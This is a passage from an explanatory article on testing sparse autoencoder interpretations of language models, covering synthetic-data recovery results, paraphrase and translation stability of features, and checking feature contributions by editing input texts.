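These baselines are less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a large change in a space where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Every version also had some parts that were trained on the data. The results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, but the baselines were partly trained, so the results don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

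Artificial data provide more direct evidence, because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, and one of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, which strictly limits the number of active features on each input, found 99.9% of the true directions.

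When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, the best SAE found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. A sum of features can therefore reproduce much of an activation even if most of its terms don't correspond to anything the model represents separately.

### Edited texts and measured effects

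Researchers can test an explanation by editing the input text instead of changing the model's activations directly. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning, so a concept present in both versions should score about the same. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an SAE feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 and kept only the k highest-scoring features for each token.

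From the smallest SAE to the largest, the share fell from 99.8% to 95.6% for common features and from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare ones. A separate comparison showed that the number of features kept (k) caused these drops, not dictionary size. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the share for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved.

Rare features often score only slightly above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Training the SAE to keep features ranked above their closest competitors raised the share by 8.8 percentage points. Some failures may be legitimate, because a feature that tracks a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase replaces that word.

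Translation can expose the same problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it should have been named "the English phrase 'living room'".

To test a contribution, researchers need edits that change the concept and as little else as possible. Suppose they replace the insult in each of 200 messages with a neutral remark. They can then compare the change predicted by the weighted sum with the real change in the model's output:

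predicted change = Σ wᵢ × (score after edit − score before edit)

If the average insult score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is +3.0, and the other scores stay the same, the weighted sum predicts that the logit for blocking will drop by 2.4. The actual drop might be very different.

| Measured drop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | The contribution is about right for these edits |
| 0.2 | The probe reads insults, but the model hardly uses them |
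| 4.0 | The model reacts to insults more strongly than the sum shows |

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so researchers should also compare the two changes for each pair of messages. A match is informative only if each edit changes just the intended concept. Removing an insult may also make a message shorter or friendlier, and the model may react to that instead.

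Editing the text and removing a feature can also give different results without either being wrong. An edit changes everything the model computes from the text, while removing a feature changes one part of one layer. If other tokens or features also carry information about the insult, removing one feature may have little effect even though the insult strongly affects the decision.

Edited texts are also useful for language models with concept layers, such as Steerling-8B from Madsen and colleagues. Comparing matched texts with and without an insult can test whether the "insult" term changes with the presence of insults, and whether the unnamed terms change too.
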